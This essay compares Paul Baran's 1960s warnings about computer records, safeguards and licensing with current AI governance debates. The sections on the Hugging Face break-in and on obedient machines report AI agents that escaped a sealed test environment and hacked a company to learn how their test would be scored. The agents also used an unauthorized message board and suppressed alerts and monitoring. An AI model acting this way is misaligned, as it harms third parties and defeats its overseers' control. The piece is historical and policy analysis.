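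In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave the idea an exact definition, now known as differential privacy. Adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any given set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where the agency chooses ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so anyone who sees the answers can learn little about a person that they couldn't have learned without that person's record.

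The Census Bureau deliberately added error to its 2020 census statistics because it feared that outsiders would reconstruct people's answers from its tables. Lee (2025), in *Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force Response to the RFI*, supports such methods but wants the government to check that the altered figures are still accurate enough for each use. The added error matters more for smaller groups, so statistics about a small town can be poor.

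Some of the matching that Richard Ruggles wanted can now be done without pooling the files. Lee describes how Estonia compared education records with tax records although the law forbade the two agencies to share them. The technique, secure multi-party computation, splits each number into random-looking pieces. In a simple version, an employer with a payroll of 70 sends 112 to one computer and minus 42 to another. Every other employer does the same with its own split. Each computer adds up its pieces, and the two sums together give the true total, though neither computer receives any employer's actual payroll figure. Employers in Boston used such a technique to study pay gaps.

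The idea of a National Data Center returned in 2017, when a federal commission proposed a National Secure Data Service to help researchers link government data. It sounds much like the service office Edgar Dunn wanted in 1965. Lee's group would clearly separate using records for statistics from using them to make decisions about the people in them. That is a much better answer to Horton than Baran could give, but it still relies on officials to keep the two uses separate.

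### Scores in place of judgment

In 1968 Baran wrote a paper whose long title ends in *A Little Caution in the Haste to Number*. In the abstract, which dredmorbius reproduces, he complained that loan and insurance companies were using computers to screen out the riskiest groups. He wrote that businesses couldn't get fire or burglary insurance in the districts that most needed it, and that many people could no longer get insurance or a job because of poor health, little education or an old offense that earlier generations would have managed to hide. He estimated that 40 percent of urban youth, and 90 percent of Black urban youth, would have some brush with the law, and asked what future they had if an arrest record barred them forever. Gallagher had similarly said at the hearings that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets".

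All of this can happen even when the records are accurate. If one insurer refuses to cover a street, it does little harm as long as the shopkeepers can go to another. But if every insurer consults similar records and reaches the same conclusion, the street has no insurance, even though each company has acted sensibly. Baran blamed the harm on "everybody doing this at once".

This forecast deserves only modest credit, because lenders and insurers had for decades used paper maps to refuse whole neighborhoods. But Baran did see that computers would let them do the same to individuals. Congress dealt with part of the problem two years later, when the Fair Credit Reporting Act stopped credit bureaus from reporting most arrests after seven years.

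Recent disputes over automated decisions resemble the one Baran raised, but they focus on discrimination and the right to challenge a decision. The GDPR restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and in 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 join a suit against Workday, a company whose software they blame for screening them out. Success in these cases wouldn't resolve Baran's complaint, because a score that is accurate and open to challenge can still shut the same people out everywhere.

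### Television, candidates and cities

By 1969 Baran was also worried about television. In *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*, he observed that nearly every ideological group already had its own newspapers, from the student underground to the far-right John Birch Society. With enough television channels, each group could have its own "models of reality, without overlap", and he wondered whether members of different groups could ever talk to one another again.

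People have been saying this about cable news and social media for years, so Baran anticipated the debate very closely. The evidence that his prediction came true is weaker. Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues reviewed the research in *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation* (2022) and found that only a small minority get their news from just one political side. Baran also imagined that viewers would pick their own channels. Although he had spent four years warning about records, he didn't foresee companies using records of what people watch to choose their next program.

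Baran also warned about the selling of candidates. He expected public relations firms to hire an actor, give him a script that a computer had fitted to the public's latest fears, and run ten-second clips until the polls predicted success. This had partly happened already, since Californians had elected the actor Ronald Reagan governor in 1966. Baran's script was for everybody, whereas the complaint in later scandals such as Cambridge Analytica was that campaigns used personal data to send different voters different messages. He also thought that money could buy the 30 or 40 percentage points that decide a major election, which is almost certainly far too high. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), pooled 49 field experiments and put their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate at zero.

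Some of his lighter predictions came true. He repeated a claim, popular among programmers, that the richest man in the world in 2000 would be a computer programmer, and Bill Gates was the richest that year.

Baran's prediction about cities failed. He reasoned that people gather in cities to communicate, so once they could communicate by wire, cities might become as outdated as the small farm and be left to the poor. He seemed right in the 1970s, when New York lost more than 800,000 people, mostly for other reasons, but by 2020 the city had more residents than ever. Although remote work has emptied many offices since then, the programmers he expected to grow rich crowded into San Francisco and paid very high rents to be near one another.

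### Light encryption and the telephone button

Baran was right that organizations should encrypt both their lines and their stored files, but wrong that a light code would be enough. He overlooked that a code gets easier to break as computers improve. If a 1966 computer needed a year to break a code, a computer 10,000 times as powerful, the figure he gave Horton, would need about 53 minutes. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted data and break the code later, when computers are faster.

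The US government made a similar misjudgment in 1977, when it adopted a standard code with a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every key, but costs the user almost nothing. Baran knew that computer logic was getting cheap, so he might have concluded that a weak code had little advantage.

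Something like the telephone button Baran imagined now exists. American telephone companies let customers dial a code after a harassing call to have it traced for the police, and caller ID shows the number before anyone picks up. Baran thought the button would soon get rid of unwanted callers, but internet calling made it easy to fake a number, and Americans still get billions of automated calls a month.

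The button would also have served as a surveillance device by linking the telephone company's files to the police. Baran had warned about this sort of interconnection a few minutes earlier in the same talk.

A case much like Baran's example reached the Supreme Court in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A man robbed a woman in Baltimore in 1976 and then made threatening and obscene calls to her. The police, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to record the numbers he dialed, and caught him. The Court held that they hadn't needed a warrant, because callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they give the company. The government later relied on that decision to defend the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

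## How much do his warnings have in common with today's concerns about AI?

Baran's warnings about personal records rested on a more general argument about dangerous technology, and many people who worry about AI now argue the same way. In his 1965 talk, as AFIPS printed it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Safeguards cost money, whether they are circuit breakers or screens around moving machinery.
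2. They buy "little visible protection", so design engineers are reluctant to add them.
3. Societies have therefore tended to pay only after a disaster. It usually took an epidemic to get a town to build sewers, and a series of fires to produce electrical codes.
4. The new data systems would cover the whole country, so adding safeguards after a calamity might cost more than planning for them.
5. Builders should therefore accept the cost at the start, as "a price to society for the privilege of building a potentially dangerous system".

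The history is about right, with some exceptions. In 1975, for example, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to contain genetically altered organisms before anyone had reported an illness from one. The difference between sewers and a national computer system also helps Baran's case, because a town could learn from an epidemic in the next town, while a country that builds one big system has no neighbor to learn from.

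The claim that late safeguards cost more is less certain, and Baran said only that they might. Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits to save storage, and organizations later spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this before 2000. But storage had been so expensive that the shortcut may still have been worth it.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the builder pays for the safeguard but doesn't bear the public's losses in a disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million during design or $10 million afterwards, and a disaster would do $20 million of damage to the public. For society as a whole, paying early is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is more than 1 in 30. The builder saves only the $10 million repair, so it gains from paying early only if the chance is more than 1 in 10. If the chance is 1 in 20, a self-interested builder will leave the safeguard out. Baran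 noticed that engineers were reluctant and hoped to persuade them, but persuasion doesn't change the builder's costs, so somebody has to require the safeguard or make the builder pay for the damage.

### From self-regulation to licensing

In 1965 Baran wanted computer designers to act before "Big Brother" forced them to. He thought regulatory agencies start out effective and then decline, as the original staff leave and people from the regulated industry replace them. He didn't see where else an agency could find competent people who knew the business.

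By 1967, Baran had come to see a role for government. In *The Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1967), he listed professional licensing standards among the most basic regulations that computer utilities would need, because they would help protect privacy. He also wanted to remove the economic advantage that communications rules gave large companies. In *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1968), he suggested that the federal government consider licensing the people who worked on these systems.

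This was a limited change of mind. Baran had objected to officials overseeing designers and judging complex systems they didn't fully understand. Licensing instead assesses a person's training and character, and it gives a programmer something to lose by following an employer's bad orders. But a licensing board also needs competent people who know the business, so Baran's objection applies to it too.

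In *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy*, Baran proposed that engineering schools balance training in quantitative methods with teaching about how individuals and organizations behave. The proposal fits reasonably well with licensing, but it suggests that he had become less hopeful about practicing engineers. In Las Vegas he had told them that a "wonderful opportunity" awaited them.

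Baran ended his 1969 paper on the new communications media with a postscript comparing them to fire, "neither villain nor hero". He wrote that their role would depend on how people used them. But he admitted that he was becoming uncomfortable and that they might be "too powerful a social force to be left to chance", though he did not say who should take charge of them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

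On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

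Much of what followed fits Baran's account of sewers and fires. By 23 July, members of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could give the order in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill's sponsors are unlikely to have written all of it in two days, so they had probably seen the danger before the break-in got others to listen.

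In August OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which is a lot for protection that customers can't see.

But OpenAI had already addressed the subject in May, when it published a framework that matched its practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covered loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot easily stop it. In this case some laws and safeguards were in place before the accident, and the safeguards failed. Baran's argument helps builders decide when to add safeguards, but it does little to help them find out whether those safeguards work.

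Baran assumed that the engineers who build a system understand it best. That is only partly true of AI, because developers train a model instead of writing out its behavior, and they often can't predict what it will do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers should have to document safety before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI says that full safety cases for AI are still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

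Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at three stages. Researchers first keep a model in a sealed environment. Staff then use it under close monitoring, and finally the public gets it, with further protection against misuse. The model has to pass a review before each move. OpenAI set these rules for itself, much as Baran had wanted the computer industry to do.

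California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and wants a court to supervise the company. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but if every laboratory knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

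The suit rests partly on the law of public nuisance, which courts have long used against people who foul rivers with sewage. Bonta asks for $2,500 for each violation of a business law by each of the two defendants. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, this would come to about $400,000. That would matter little to OpenAI, just as a $500 fine had mattered little to Washington's obscene callers. Courts can instead count each person misled, which would make the total far higher. Bonta also asks for orders requiring the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would go some way toward making the builder pay for the danger it creates.

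### Licenses for people and for models

Congress is still arguing about how much power the government should have over AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. In 2023, they proposed requiring companies that develop the most powerful models to get a license from an independent body.

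Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has circulated a milder bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published in October 2026, the bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a license. The government could block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Baran proposed to license people, whereas most of this dispute is about companies and their models. Licensing evaluators would come closest to his idea, since they do much the same job as the outside inspectors on his 1965 list of safeguards. Officials who had to approve every model would need the expertise that he thought agencies could not keep. Approval might also favor large companies that can afford the paperwork, and Baran wanted to reduce their advantage.

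OpenAI has changed its position more often than Baran did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, then told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require AI developers to secure their systems.

### Obedient machines

The main difference between Baran's warnings and the fear of losing control of AI is that he assumed computers would do what people programmed them to do. In his 1965 talk, the danger comes from people who misuse files. In 1969 he expected power to go to whoever could program a computer best, who would be "in the driver's seat".

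He came closest to describing a runaway process in the same paper, though the machine in his example would still carry out voters' instructions. He imagined television viewers voting by pushbutton on any issue put before the nation. At first, advertisers and politicians would use the votes to plan their campaigns. The last step would be to connect the buttons to "the action machine", which would put the majority's wish into effect at once. Baran worried that this would leave no room for error or for the rights of minorities.

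The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no instructions to attack it. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that hundreds of agents had taken part and had communicated through an unauthorized message board. They seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test they were taking.

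It hardly mattered to Hugging Face whether the intruder was a gangster or a program, because Baran's advice is good in both cases. He told designers to assume that other people are less honest than themselves but "just as diabolically clever". OpenAI was in a stranger position, because the intruder was its own system. Baran's scheme relied on alarms that reached an honest operator, and the corrupt clerk in a licensing office could not switch them off. According to California's complaint, as Boone describes it, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

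Other people in the 1960s did write about machines that escape human purposes. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine may act too fast for anyone to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine more intelligent than any human would be able to design even better machines. It would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

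Baran could easily have come across such ideas. The talk printed just before his in the Las Vegas proceedings ends with a story about Wiener. A year later, in the RAND paper *Computers and Our Future*, Maron (1966) asked what would happen if a computer controlling a complex situation acted before a human could intervene. He also wondered whether people might hand a decision to a machine and find that it "did what we asked, but that it was not what we wanted". He included the danger to privacy in the same list. Baran's 1965 talk was about privacy, but neither it nor the 1969 paper mentions a machine that defeats its operator's purpose.

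### Four tests for a precursor

"Precursor" can mean someone who said something similar earlier or, in a stronger sense, someone whose work later thinkers drew on. The historian Quentin Skinner gave reasons to distrust the word in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He complained that historians turn an old writer's few scattered remarks into a doctrine that only came later. For example, some historians had credited Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, with a view on the separation of powers, an idea that arose some two centuries after his death. Skinner held that we can't say a person meant something if he could never have accepted it as a correct description of what he meant.

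This rule helps with the first test, whether Baran shared the concern of people who worry about AI now. He could have agreed that he told builders to pay for safeguards early and warned that people would misuse powerful computers. Both points belong to the debate about AI risk, which covers misuse and faulty design as well as loss of control. His remark about fire is not enough to credit him with a warning about loss of control.

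Baran's warnings were only moderately original. The organizers of the Las Vegas conference had invited nine speakers to discuss how computers were affecting society, so his audience expected a talk like his. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of neglecting safety to save money, came out the same week. In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein had described the decline of regulatory agencies. Baran's contribution was to apply these ideas to linked computer files and to propose specific safeguards.

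There is hardly any evidence that Baran influenced thinking about AI. The later writers who quote his social papers, such as Holt in *Flow*, are interested in other subjects, and no prominent writer on AI risk or AI governance appears to have drawn on those papers. Wiener and Good did influence thinking about AI. Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Nick Bostrom quotes Good in *Superintelligence* (2014). Wiener also influenced engineers of Baran's time. MIT Technology Review credits him with shaping Robert Fano's fear of a dangerous gap in power between people with access to computers and people without it.

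A resemblance between Baran's warnings and today's concerns about AI does not by itself show that he influenced them. Skinner held that a historian must also show that the later writer could not have found the idea anywhere else. OpenAI could have found the case for early safeguards in many places, and it names aviation and nuclear power as its models.

The philosopher Richard Rorty defended a different use of old writers in *The Historiography of Philosophy* (1984). He thought we could bring them into our own arguments as long as we knew we were doing so. Baran is useful in this way because he first trusted the industry to regulate itself and was calling for licensing within two years. Anyone who now proposes self-regulation for AI companies should be able to explain why he was wrong to change his mind, although his example doesn't prove that those companies need licensing.

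Baran made so many forecasts that some were bound to come true, so any judgment of his accuracy should also count the misses. He was wrong about cities and about light encryption. His 1969 predictions about work are the closest to current worries about AI. He thought computers would replace many clerks and then many of their managers, though he expected new jobs to open as old ones disappeared. He correctly foresaw that buyers would get prices and specifications directly from a computer and need fewer salesmen. He also thought computers could make pharmacists obsolete, because he believed they did little except relabel packages and check on doctors. But the United States now has more than 300,000 pharmacists, well over twice as many as when he wrote.
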